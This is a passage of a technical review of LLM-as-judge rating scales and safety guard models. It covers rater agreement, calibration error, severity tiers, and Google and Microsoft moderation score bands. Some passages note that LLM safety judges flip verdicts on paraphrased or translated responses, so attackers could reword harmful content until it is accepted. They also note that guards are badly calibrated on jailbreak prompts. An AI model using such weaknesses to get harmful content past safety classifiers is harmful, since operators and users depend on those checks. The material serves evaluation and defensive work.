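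The weakness of the 0–10 scale seems to come partly from the human raters. Agreement among the six men was 0.836 on that scale and about 0.90 on the other two, while agreement among the six women hardly changed across scales. The LLMs agreed with one another slightly more on the 0–10 scale than on either of the others.

The best range also depended on the task. It was 0–100 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and 0–10 for rating open-ended chatbot answers. Liu and colleagues likewise found that the best range varied across judges and datasets. A team that rates harm therefore has little reason to adopt 0–5 based on its average performance.

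Li and colleagues also converted all scores to a range from 0 to 1 and measured how well each LLM agreed with itself across the three scales, which is a more useful result for harm ratings. Average agreement was 0.949 for ToxiGen but 0.740 for open-ended chatbot answers, where Mistral 7B scored 0.479. Changing the range may matter little when the harm is easy for the LLM to recognise, and much more when the rubric leaves room for interpretation. Some of the inconsistency would probably appear even on a single scale, because the LLMs ran at a temperature of 1.

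### The same item scored again

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that LLM judges gave inconsistent scores when they rated the same text repeatedly, and that in the worst case the ratings were almost arbitrary. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of this variation by making the judge always report its most likely score. Message A would get a 2 every time, which looks reliable but hides how likely the other scores were.

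Rewording the text being judged is a stricter test. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) had six LLMs judge responses to about 350 safety prompts in six languages. The judges disagreed with one another, by amounts that varied between safety criteria, and often changed their own verdicts when a response was paraphrased or translated. According to the paper, attackers could exploit these changes by rewording a harmful response until the judge accepts it. Some of the changes may be correct, since a translated insult can be milder than the original, but a good paraphrase of dangerous instructions should be just as dangerous.

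In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) changed the judge's instructions but not the items being rated. They made three variants of each prompt: one with typos in five words, one with three added line breaks, and one with five verbs or adjectives replaced by synonyms. Seven LLMs, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used the original and all three variants to rate summaries, conversations, chatbot replies and AI-generated images. The study did not include ratings of harm.

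Choi and colleagues fitted a graded response model to each judge's ratings. Every item has one latent quality, which stays the same across the four prompts, while each prompt has its own slope and cut points. Two measures then describe the judge's consistency:

- Prompt consistency starts with how much latent quality varies among items that received the same rating. The model gives one such figure for each prompt, and the measure is the standard deviation of the four figures divided by their mean. Choi and colleagues accept values up to 0.10.
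- Marginal reliability is the share of the variation in estimated quality that does not come from estimation error. They accept values of 0.70 or more.

No judge met both standards on every criterion. For the fluency of summaries, GPT-4o had a prompt consistency of 0.06. The smaller GPT-4o-mini had 0.60, so trivial edits to the prompt had a large effect on what its rating levels meant. Image ratings were the most sensitive to the prompt, with prompt consistency values from 0.16 to 1.32, even though their marginal reliability was high, at 0.80 to 0.96.

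The prompt measure doesn't detect a uniform shift in ratings, which can matter to operators. Suppose a typo makes a judge rate every item exactly one level higher, and no item was already at the top level. The same items would still share a rating, so the measure would be a perfect 0. But an operator that blocks everything rated 4 or more would start blocking the items that used to get a 3. The model's cut points would reveal the shift, so evaluators should report those too.

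Choi and colleagues assess agreement with people separately, by comparing the latent quality estimated from LLM ratings with that estimated from human ratings. For text, LLM and human ratings correlated at about 0.2 to 0.5, and latent quality generally rose with the human score. For images, the correlations were close to zero. The LLMs therefore rated something in the images reliably, but it was apparently not what the people were rating.

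More detailed instructions generally made the judges less sensitive to small prompt edits, but also asking for an explanation had mixed effects. When GPT-4o rated how natural a conversation sounded, its prompt consistency score (lower is better) improved from 0.28 to 0.10 with detailed instructions, and to 0.01 when it also gave an explanation. GPT-4o-mini's score worsened from 0.21 with detailed instructions to 0.47 when it also gave an explanation. Neither change improved marginal reliability much.

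The number of levels had a clearer effect on marginal reliability. For three conversation qualities, Choi and colleagues replaced the original three-level scale with five- and seven-level scales. These are the averages across the seven judges.

| Quality rated | Three levels | Five levels | Seven levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Coherence | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Engagingness | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

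Almost all the gain came from going from three levels to five, much as in the experiments with human raters. But the model estimates an item's quality from the judge's own ratings under four nearly identical prompts. If a judge always overrates long conversations, the model counts that bias as true quality, and a finer scale also measures the bias more precisely.

### When the rubric permits two levels

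Some disagreement remains even when the judge and the human annotators are each consistent, because the rubric allows more than one answer. For example, a severity rubric might define level 2 as rude banter and level 4 as a threat of violence. Without more context, a careful annotator could reasonably choose either level for the ambulance message.

Some items have more than one reasonable rating, which *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls rating indeterminacy. Most rating forms force people to choose one answer, and people and LLMs may choose differently among the reasonable ones. Suppose the LLM and all the human raters consider both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable for a comment. If most people then choose "not toxic" and the LLM chooses "toxic", an agreement coefficient counts this as an error, although the LLM and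 the people interpret the comment in the same way.

The alternative is to let raters select every answer they find reasonable. Let β be the chance that someone who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". Then

share who accept "toxic" = share who chose "toxic" + β × share who chose "not toxic"

If 40% of raters choose "toxic" and β is 0.3, the share who find "toxic" reasonable is 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.60, or 58%. A platform that removes comments when at least half of raters find "toxic" reasonable would remove this one, but it would leave the comment up if it relied on the forced choices.

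Guerdan and colleagues estimated β for LLM judges by asking each model to rate every item ten times in both formats. For the fluency of summaries, β is the probability that a judge accepts "fluent" after choosing the opposite, and it ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53 across models. LLMs therefore differ in how they choose between answers they find equally acceptable, so comparing their forced choices can make a worse judge look better.

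One paper tested nine LLMs as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by standard agreement measures performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using all acceptable answers. An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), tested five LLMs on the toxicity of online comments and found a performance loss of 34%.

These figures show how badly standard validation can go wrong, but not how often it does. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to assume values of β for people and used the range they had found for LLMs. Human annotators might have a much lower β.

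The simplest remedy is to state in the rubric what raters should do when two answers fit. For a yes/no question, the rubric can include a clearly defined "maybe" option. A middle severity level is not a substitute, because an annotator who can't decide between 2 and 4 may be sure that 3 is wrong. If the rubric can't settle such cases, evaluators can ask raters for every level they consider acceptable. Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting both a single answer and all acceptable answers for just 100 items recovered most of the benefit.

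### Consistent LLMs that differ from people

In *StereoTales*, 247 people in Britain and 23 LLMs rated 1,580 associations between personal characteristics, such as being Jewish and working in finance. They used a five-level scale to judge whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype. About eight people rated each one.

The LLMs' ratings of the same association had an average standard deviation of 0.61, compared with 1.00 for the people's ratings. Some of this gap may arise because the researchers used the median of three ratings from each LLM for every association, which reduces noise, but only a single rating from each person.

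The LLMs agreed with one another but only moderately with people. The average LLM rating had a correlation of 0.64 with the average human rating. Correlations for individual LLMs ranged from 0.46 to 0.59, so averaging 23 models helped only a little.

Noise in the human ratings explains part of the shortfall. With about eight raters per association and a standard deviation of 1.00, the highest possible correlation is about 0.79.

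The remaining differences between LLM and human ratings are systematic. On average, the LLMs rated stereotypes involving age, religion, income or immigration status 0.13 to 0.31 points less harmful than people did, and those involving gender 0.12 points more harmful. This pattern largely persisted after the researchers subtracted each rater's average, so correcting for overall leniency would not remove it. The pattern does not prove that the LLMs are wrong, because the human ratings came from a single British panel that was about 90% White.

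The LLMs also chose level 5, the top of the scale, less often than people did (1.7% of ratings, compared with 5.2%), but they chose level 1 about as often. An operator that acted only on a rating of 5 would therefore act about a third as often if it replaced its human raters with these LLMs. This difference is hard to see in the averages, because the LLMs' mean rating was only 0.11 points lower.

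Agreement among LLMs is also a poor guide to which items people find hard. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted separate Rasch models to ratings of 1,600 summaries by eight people and 17 LLMs. Estimates of quality from the two groups had a rank correlation of 0.37. The paper also estimated how hard each summary was to rate on criteria such as fluency and coherence, by measuring how far its ratings on each criterion differed from the Rasch models' predictions. The correlation between people and LLMs on this measure was only 0.09. Comparing expert raters with the larger LLMs raised the correlation for quality to 0.69, but not the correlation for difficulty. If harm ratings behave similarly, a platform that asks for human review only when its LLM judges disagree will miss many of the cases that divide people.

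### Separating granularity from wording

The experiments vary different things, and only some of them bear on how many levels a harm scale should have.

| Comparison | What changed | What the result concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, most likely score and mean | Only the calculation after the LLM's answer | Information lost by reporting one level |
| Wang and colleagues, 9 and 99 levels | Number of levels | Granularity |
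| Choi and colleagues, three to seven levels | Number of levels | Granularity |
| Choi and colleagues, typos, line breaks and synonyms | Judge's instructions | Wording |
| *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* | Wording or language of the rated response | Wording |
| Li and colleagues, three ranges | Range of numbers, and possibly how many of them raters used | Cannot separate range from granularity |

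Even tests of granularity change the prompt a little, because a five-level rubric needs two more descriptions than a three-level one. The new descriptions may be clearer or vaguer than the old ones, so better reliability on the longer scale could come from the extra levels or the extra text.

An evaluator could separate the effect of a coarser scale from the effect of a new prompt by asking an LLM to rate harmful messages on a 99-level scale and saving the probability of every level. Adding up the probabilities in groups of 11 gives a nine-level rating from the same prompt, so any loss of accuracy comes from the coarser levels alone. Comparing that rating with one from a prompt that asks for nine levels directly shows how much the new prompt changes the answer. The evaluator would also need to run each prompt more than once to check whether the difference between prompts is larger than the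 difference between runs of the same prompt.

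## Calibration and severity scores in safety classifiers

Most guard models are language models fine-tuned to answer "safe" or "unsafe". Like an LLM judge, a guard model assigns a probability to each possible answer, so an operator can calculate the probability that content is harmful and compare it with a threshold based on how bad each type of error would be. This works only if the probability is calibrated, and even a calibrated probability does not measure how severe the harm would be.

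### From token scores to a probability

Before choosing a token, a language model gives each one a raw score called a logit. To get a harm probability, an operator takes the logits z of the two answer tokens and ignores all the others:

p = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

If the ambulance message gets a logit of 5.00 for "unsafe" and 5.16 for "safe", p is 0.46. Logits of 1.00 and 1.16 would give the same result, because p depends only on the difference between the two logits.

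Training pushes p towards 1 for examples labelled unsafe and towards 0 for those labelled safe. The best value of p for a message is the share of similar messages that annotators called unsafe. If annotators always call both crude insults and bomb recipes unsafe, p should be close to 1 for both.

The probability that a message is unsafe may still rise with severity at the mild end of the scale, where annotators disagree. If they call half of level-1 messages, 95% of level-2 messages and all level-3 and level-4 messages unsafe, a calibrated probability separates level 1 from level 2 but not level 3 from level 4.

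*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested guard models on AI-written responses that experts had rated for severity. The probability the models assigned to "unsafe" was only weakly correlated with the severity level. All the models tended to be overconfident about the milder responses.

### Expected calibration error

Studies of guard models usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). A prediction's confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. The analyst sorts predictions into bins by confidence, compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, and averages the gaps:

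ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

For example, suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions at four levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10 | 7 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 0.65 | 10 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 0.85 | 20 | 18 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.95 | 60 | 48 | 0.15 | 0.090 |

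With bins 0.1 wide, each row has its own bin and the ECE is 0.13. With bins 0.2 wide, the last two rows share a bin. The classifier is underconfident in one row and overconfident in the other, so the errors partly cancel and the ECE falls to 0.11. With a single bin from 0.5 to 1, the ECE is 0.08.

Merging bins never raises the measured error. Very narrow bins tend to overstate it, because chance creates gaps between confidence and accuracy when a bin holds few predictions. A perfectly calibrated classifier would show an average gap of about 0.10 in a bin of ten predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8.

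The usual ECE also combines "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, which can hide errors that matter to an operator. Suppose a classifier gives half its messages a p of 0.9 and the other half a p of 0.1. If 80% of the high-scoring messages and none of the low-scoring ones are harmful, 90% of its verdicts are correct. Its confidence in every verdict is also 0.9, so the ECE is 0. But both values of p are 0.1 too high, and an operator who blocks messages above a threshold of 0.05 would block all the low-scoring messages even though they are harmless. Binning by p instead of confidence would give an ECE of 0.10.

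### The first broad test of guard models

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guard models on 12 datasets, using 15 bins. All nine could rate responses, and six could also rate prompts.

WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 0.144, and the original Llama Guard had the highest, at 0.285. On responses, the averages ranged from 0.114 for MD-Judge to 0.280 for a HarmBench classifier. Several models, including WildGuard and Llama Guard, gave most of their predictions a confidence above 90%.

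A guard's average calibration error is a poor guide to its error on a particular kind of content. WildGuard's ECE was 0.044 on one set of prompts and 0.338 on another. On jailbreak prompts, which are rewritten to get past safety measures, the six guards had ECEs between 0.349 and 0.693. ECE also varied with the model that wrote the response. One HarmBench classifier had an ECE of 0.030 on responses from Qwen and 0.301 on those from Solar.

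Liu and colleagues tried three corrections that need no retraining:

- Temperature scaling divides both logits by a number T. A T above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5.
- Contextual calibration gives the guard a blank message and divides each label's probability by the one it received for the blank.
- Batch calibration does much the same with the average over a batch of real messages.

The table averages the published ECEs across guards.

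| Text rated | No correction | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts (six guards) | 0.211 | 0.205 | 0.215 | 0.257 |
| Responses (nine guards) | 0.213 | 0.198 | 0.264 | 0.214 |

None of the corrections helped much on average. Contextual calibration improved five of the six guards on prompts but raised WildGuard's ECE from 0.144 to 0.241, probably because the method treats any difference between the label probabilities for a blank message as bias. WildGuard gave the blank message a 99.5% probability of being safe, which is reasonable. The method corrects for this by dividing by the blank-message probabilities, which turns a 1% chance of harm into 67%.

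Batch calibration did worst where harmful prompts were most common. On the two prompt datasets that contain only harmful prompts, it raised WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) from about 0.05 to between 0.25 and 0.31, because it treated the high average score as a bias to remove when that average was correct.

### Newer guards and newer tests

Guards released since then are not clearly better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 guards on seven benchmarks, one of which contains only harmless prompts that look dangerous. The table shows seven of the guards.

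| Guard | Average ECE | Lowest ECE on a benchmark | Highest ECE on a benchmark | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.019 | 0.160 | 0.085 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.025 | 0.266 | 0.098 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.021 | 0.238 | 0.104 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 0.118 | 0.025 | 0.295 | 0.108 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 0.034 | 0.271 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.032 | 0.269 | 0.113 |
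| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.258 | 0.033 | 0.654 | 0.207 |

Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, both from 2025, had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, both from 2024. Qwen3Guard 8B was the best of the 13 classifiers at ranking unsafe items above safe ones, so a classifier can rank items well without being well calibrated.

Lek and colleagues' own model, LLaDA-Guard, hides words in the message and predicts them twice, once assuming the message is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. The score depends on which assumption predicts the words better. It therefore draws on evidence from the whole text, whereas ordinary guard models' scores often jumped to near certainty when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared.

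Some of the measured calibration error comes from differences in policy, since a guard can be well calibrated for one definition of harm and badly calibrated for another. Qwen3Guard's highest ECE was on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where Lek and colleagues ran the model in strict mode, which treats "controversial" content as unsafe. The dataset's labels are permissive, and Qwen3Guard 8B's F1 on it rises from 68.8 in strict mode to 81.3 in loose mode.

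Expected calibration errors (ECEs) from different papers are hard to compare because prompt templates, test items and binning can all change the result. For example, WildGuard's ECE on ToxicChat was 0.198 in the 2024 study and 0.080 in the 2026 study.

Retraining can improve calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guard models to be more robust to paraphrasing, which cut the ECE of Llama Guard models on the BeaverTails benchmark by 35 to 40%. Llama Guard 3 8B still had an ECE of at least 0.229 afterwards. Granite Guardian models started with better calibration on that benchmark and kept it after retraining. Lek and colleagues also found Granite Guardian 2B better calibrated than Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails, but on the harmless prompts the Granite model had the highest ECE in their study, 0.654.

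*ProbGuard* (2026) instead trains a guard with probabilities derived from language models' output distributions as the target, so that the guard can estimate risk from the first few tokens of a response.

### Low calibration error with many missed harms

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four guard models with six general-purpose LLMs on the same items. This comparison used about 200 items from each of six benchmarks, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items.

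| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose LLMs (average) | 33% | 18% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 35% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13% | 11% | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 4% | 50% | 0.178 |
| Aegis 7B | 19% | 17% | 0.076 |

WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because each had trained on data related to one of the benchmarks. Without those overlaps, the guards' average ECE was 0.13, still lower than that of the general-purpose models.

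A classifier can have a low ECE and still miss many harmful items. Among the five general-purpose models that Hu ranked, OLMo 2 7B had the lowest ECE (0.127) but missed 54% of harmful items. Its ECE was 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on harmless ones.

Temperature scaling worked much better in Hu's study than in the 2024 study by Liu and colleagues. It cut the ECE of the general-purpose models by factors of 2.8 to 6.0, with Gemma 2 9B's falling from 0.169 to 0.037. Hu fitted each temperature on half of the items and tested it on the other half, whereas Liu and colleagues fitted theirs on one benchmark and applied it to the rest. The studies also used different models, but the contrast suggests that operators should fit the temperature on their own content.

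Temperature scaling keeps the scores in the same order and never moves one across 0.5, but it can change decisions at other thresholds. For example, a logit difference of −3 gives a probability of 0.05 before scaling and 0.27 after scaling with T = 3. An operator who blocks messages scoring above 0.1 would allow this message before scaling and block it afterwards.

A classifier calibrated on a balanced benchmark will be miscalibrated on a platform where harm is rare, because calibration depends on the share of items that are harmful. A score that means a 90% chance of harm when half the items are harmful means about an 8% chance when only 1% are. A harassment campaign also changes this share, which puts cut points out of date.

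Hu also tested a coarse rating by asking the six general-purpose models to state their confidence from 1 to 10. For all six, stated confidence had a lower ECE than token probabilities (0.189 versus 0.368 for Llama 3.1 8B), but it was worse at showing which verdicts were wrong. For Qwen2.5 32B, if a reviewer takes the least confident verdicts first, the remaining error rate, averaged over different amounts of review, is 0.067 with stated confidence and 0.048 with token probabilities. A ten-level rating can therefore be better calibrated but less useful for choosing which verdicts to review. The stated confidence came from the model's written answer, so the coarser scale may not be the only reason for these differences.

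### Ratings of a response that depend on the prompt

A guard's score for a response can also reflect the prompt. Lek and colleagues paired 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of responses flagged as unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 points for WildGuard. The share hardly changed for NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which use separate templates for prompts and responses. An operator who uses response scores to measure how often a chatbot causes harm may partly be measuring how often users make unsafe requests.

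### FlexBench and movable thresholds

*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces the FlexBench benchmark, which tests whether a classifier can follow stricter or looser rules. It contains 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompt–response pairs in five severity tiers: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. Its three enforcement regimes set the boundary between safe and unsafe at different tiers.

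| Regime | Tiers that count as unsafe | Share of items that are unsafe | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Low and above | 50% | 66.7 |
| Moderate | Moderate and above | 37.5% | 54.5 |
| Loose | High and extreme | 25% | 40.0 |

FlexGuard, the team's own classifier, gives each item a severity score from 0 to 100. Operators can use the rubric's thresholds (20, 40 and 60 for the three regimes) or tune their own on labelled examples. Its developers call the score "calibrated", but the score expresses severity rather than a probability, so expected calibration error (ECE) does not apply to it.

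The other classifiers also got a threshold for each regime, tuned on the same validation data. The threshold applied to the token probability for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, and to the severity level for BingoGuard and PKU-SafeRLHF. PKU-SafeRLHF rates only responses. The table shows F1 scores.

| Classifier | Prompts: strict | Prompts: moderate | Prompts: loose | Responses: strict | Responses: moderate | Responses: loose |
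|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | 83.99 | 83.08 | 78.26 | 75.81 | 82.68 | 82.38 |
| FlexGuard, rubric thresholds | 80.63 | 83.60 | 76.63 | 75.81 | 83.22 | 77.03 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 83.01 | 75.23 | 67.06 | 69.16 | 81.16 | 79.52 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.76 | 74.41 | 59.20 | 66.67 | 54.55 | 74.61 |
| BingoGuard 8B | 81.83 | 72.53 | 68.31 | 74.80 | 78.35 | 76.61 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF 8B | – | – | – | 74.54 | 81.96 | 74.15 |

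On prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 fell by 16 points from the strict regime to the loose one, while FlexGuard's fell by less than 6. Part of any such drop occurs because F1 tends to be lower when fewer items are unsafe. For example, a classifier that catches 80% of unsafe items and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones would have an F1 of 84 in the strict regime and 76 in the loose one. But this affects every classifier, so it does not explain FlexGuard's smaller drop.

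Tuning a threshold can also make a classifier perform worse. On responses in the moderate regime, WildGuard's F1 was 77.54 with its ordinary verdicts and 54.55 with a tuned threshold. A classifier that flagged every response would also score 54.55, so the tuned threshold was probably close to zero.

### Continuous output or graded training

Ding and colleagues' ablation study, which trained versions of FlexGuard with parts of the method removed, suggests that the model's advantage comes more from its training labels than from its continuous score. They nevertheless attribute much of the advantage to the score.

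| Training | Prompts: average F1 | Prompts: worst regime | Responses: average F1 | Responses: worst regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe/unsafe labels | 64.31 | 59.49 | 64.60 | 56.17 |
| Continuous targets made from safe/unsafe labels | 64.55 | 51.87 | 58.52 | 46.74 |
| Severity scores from an LLM judge, adjusted to fit the labels | 77.85 | 72.33 | 77.67 | 74.09 |
| The same scores, plus reinforcement learning | 81.78 | 78.26 | 80.29 | 75.81 |

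In the second version, the targets were random numbers averaging 20 for safe examples and 80 for unsafe ones. The model learned to give a number from 0 to 100, but the targets didn't indicate which unsafe examples were worse. Its average on prompts was almost the same as with yes/no labels, and its other results were worse. Once the targets reflected severity, the average on prompts rose by 13 points.

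The judge's scores were already close to a five-level rating, because the judge was told to start from a base of 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 for the five tiers and then add or subtract a few points. If the scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100, the tier alone would account for 96% of their variance. The benchmark's cutoffs also fall only between tiers, so a perfect five-level rating would get every item right.

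The results on responses fit this explanation. In their worst regimes, the level-based BingoGuard and PKU-SafeRLHF scored 74.80 and 74.15, close to FlexGuard's 75.81. PKU-SafeRLHF's score may be higher partly because 894 of the 2,000 test responses came from the dataset that supplied its training data. On six public response benchmarks, PKU-SafeRLHF averaged 73.53, compared with 88.32 for FlexGuard.

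A continuous score lets an operator correct a classifier that rates too high or too low by adjusting the threshold. With a five-tier rating, the operator can only move the threshold by a whole tier. Tuning FlexGuard's threshold raised its F1 on responses in the loose regime from 77.03 to 82.38. Ding and colleagues did not train a version on the five tiers alone, so the study cannot show how much the extra detail contributed.

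The team's labelling process also gave FlexGuard an advantage. For the benchmark, an LLM proposed a tier for each item and human annotators corrected it, though they may have left some doubtful suggestions unchanged. An LLM judge also produced FlexGuard's training scores using the same annotation instructions, so the model learned the rubric used to label the benchmark. On 1,000 training items that people labelled from scratch, the judge agreed with them on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses.

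The team then rescaled the judge's scores to fit the safe/unsafe labels in the source data, using the range 0 to 40 for safe items and 40 to 100 for unsafe ones. A score of 50 became 20 if the item was labeled "safe" and 70 if it was labeled "unsafe". This raised agreement with people by about two points, but it also made the severity scores depend partly on the source data's yes/no policy.

The lowest tiers also have a validity problem. For a high-risk request, the response rubric allows a benign rating only if the chatbot refuses or gives abstract information about risks or the law. A response that is nonsense or states an unrelated fact must therefore be rated at least "low", which counts as unsafe in the strict regime. Such a response handles the request poorly, but it may do no harm.

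### How classifiers learn severity levels

Classifiers that report levels also differ in what those levels mean, because their training labels come from different places.

| Classifier | Levels | Source of the training labels |
|---|---|---|
| BingoGuard | 0 to 4 | For harmful responses, which of four specialised text generators wrote the response |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Three severity levels | Severity labels in a dataset of 265,000 question–answer pairs |
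| Qwen3Guard | Safe, controversial, unsafe | For "controversial", conflicting predictions from models trained on different mixes of data |

BingoGuard's severity levels come from written rubrics for 11 topics. The rubrics consider seven features of a response, such as whether it gives instructions or only discusses the topic, and whether it targets individuals or groups. For privacy invasion, level 1 covers discussion, level 2 general instructions, level 3 detailed instructions and level 4 directly usable instructions. The target also changes from individuals at level 3 to groups at level 4, so that step combines two increases in severity.

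Yin and colleagues had LLMs rewrite harmful responses at each of the four harmful levels, and human annotators kept those that matched the rubric. This left between 273 and 502 examples per level. They used part of each set to fine-tune a generator for that level, then gave each new response the level of the generator that wrote it, with no further human check. A generator trained on level 3 may sometimes write a level-2 response, which would then be labelled level 3, and a classifier could learn the generators' writing styles along with severity. The classifier learns severity from only 2,600 of the 54,897 training examples, and the distinction between safe and unsafe from the rest. Experts did label all 988 examples in the test set.

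The PKU-SafeRLHF classifier in the FlexBench comparison is a Llama 3.1 8B model that Ding and colleagues trained themselves on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, whose labels also cover 19 categories of harm.

The Qwen team identified "controversial" items by varying the mix of training data, but the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* is inconsistent about the effect. It first says that doubling the share of safe examples made a model more permissive, but later says that the model with extra safe examples was the stricter one.

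The middle level is useful even though it does not measure severity. The report gives these F1 scores for versions of the 4B model trained with and without it.

| Benchmark | Two labels | Three labels, strict mode | Three labels, loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| BeaverTails (responses) | 86.0 | 86.6 | 84.8 |

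On each of these benchmarks, one of the two modes beat the two-label version, but the other did worse. An operator therefore benefits only if it knows which mode suits its policy.

FlexBench makes it possible to compare Qwen3Guard's three labels with its token probability. On prompts, the better mode for each regime had F1 scores of 82.55, 71.36 and 66.74, while tuned thresholds on the probability gave 83.01, 75.23 and 67.06. On responses, loose mode beat the tuned thresholds in all three regimes. Using the probability instead of the three labels raised F1 by at most four points, probably because Qwen3Guard had not learned severity from either.

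## How commercial moderation services band and combine harm scores

Many operators rent a filter from a cloud provider instead of running their own guard model. The provider trains the classifier and chooses the cut points, and the customer picks a setting such as "block medium and above". Which content this setting blocks depends on what "medium" measures and where it begins. If the provider rates both the probability and the severity of harm, it also depends on how the filter combines the two.

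### Google's two scores

Google offers its Gemini models through a cloud platform for businesses (formerly Vertex AI) and through a simpler developer API. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the cloud filters rate each response for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. They give each response a probability score and a severity score in each category, both from 0 to 1, and then bin each score as NEGLIGIBLE, LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH.

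Customers choose a level and a method. Under the SEVERITY method, the filter blocks a response if its probability or severity reaches the chosen level. Under the PROBABILITY method, only probability counts. The cloud platform's web console and Google's developer API use probability alone.

Suppose a chatbot had written the two messages from the sports club. The ambulance message is unlikely to be a threat but would be serious if it were, and the other is almost certainly an insult but a mild one. If the customer blocks only messages rated HIGH, the either-score method blocks both, while the probability method blocks the insult but lets the possible threat through.

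The either-score method has the opposite weakness. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for app developers, gives medical and historical discussions that mention violence as examples of content with a low probability of harm but high severity. The filter blocks these discussions if their severity reaches HIGH, however low their probability score is.

These filters are off by default in both APIs for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, though Google always blocks some content, such as child sexual abuse material, through separate filters. In the cloud API, OFF also means that the customer receives no ratings. A customer who wants ratings without blocking can choose BLOCK_NONE, but Google restricts access to that setting.

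Google's documentation is inconsistent about the other defaults. The cloud guide lists SEVERITY as the default method, but *SafetySetting*, a Google reference page from October 2025, lists the probability score. One code sample in the cloud guide also marks "block medium and above" as the default level. Customers who set both the method and the level themselves don't depend on these defaults.

### Where Google's levels begin

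The cloud guide doesn't give the cut points, but its sample outputs pair some scores with levels. The table leaves out scores below 0.05, which are all NEGLIGIBLE.

| Score | NEGLIGIBLE | LOW | MEDIUM | HIGH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.110, 0.111, 0.229 | No sample | 0.716 | 0.954 |
| Severity | 0.091, 0.190 | 0.285 | 0.308, 0.434 | No sample |

If all the samples used the same cut points, MEDIUM severity starts between 0.285 and 0.308, and LOW severity spans less than 0.12. HIGH probability starts between 0.716 and 0.954. The severity levels can't be four equal quarters of the scale, because 0.308 would then be LOW rather than MEDIUM.

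However, the samples only suggest where the levels begin, because they may not share cut points. One comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model behind the other is not given, and Google may change the filter when it releases a new model. The scores also come from different harm categories, which could have different cut points.

Google also says it rounds both scores to one decimal place, although scores in the samples have up to eight. Rounding would turn the severities 0.285 and 0.308 into 0.3, so a customer would see the same score with two different levels.

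The band labels mean different things on the severity and probability scales. A severity of 0.308 is MEDIUM, while a probability of 0.229 is NEGLIGIBLE. If that probability is calibrated, more than one in five responses with that score is harmful. The menu has no setting for a decision threshold of 0.1, which would fall inside the NEGLIGIBLE band, so an operator that needs one would have to collect the raw scores.

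### Microsoft's severity levels

Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's moderation service, rates text from 0 to 7 separately for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft intends each score to show how severe the consequences of displaying the content would be. Customers can request a four-level scale instead, which reports 0 and 1 as 0, 2 and 3 as 2, 4 and 5 as 4, and 6 and 7 as 6. Images are rated only on the four-level scale.

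| Full scale | Content | Short scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Harmless general use of violent terms | 0 |
| 1 | Terms whose meaning may depend on context | 0 |
| 2 | Fictional or real violence, not very graphic and not endorsed | 2 |
| 3 | Some graphic content, or prejudiced opinions about violence | 2 |
| 4 | Threats, violent fantasies, blaming victims, medium gore | 4 |
| 5 | Direct instructions for harming particular people or groups | 4 |
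| 6 | Extremist groups, mass killings, very graphic injuries | 6 |
| 7 | Glorifying extreme violence, or supporting or training terrorists | 6 |

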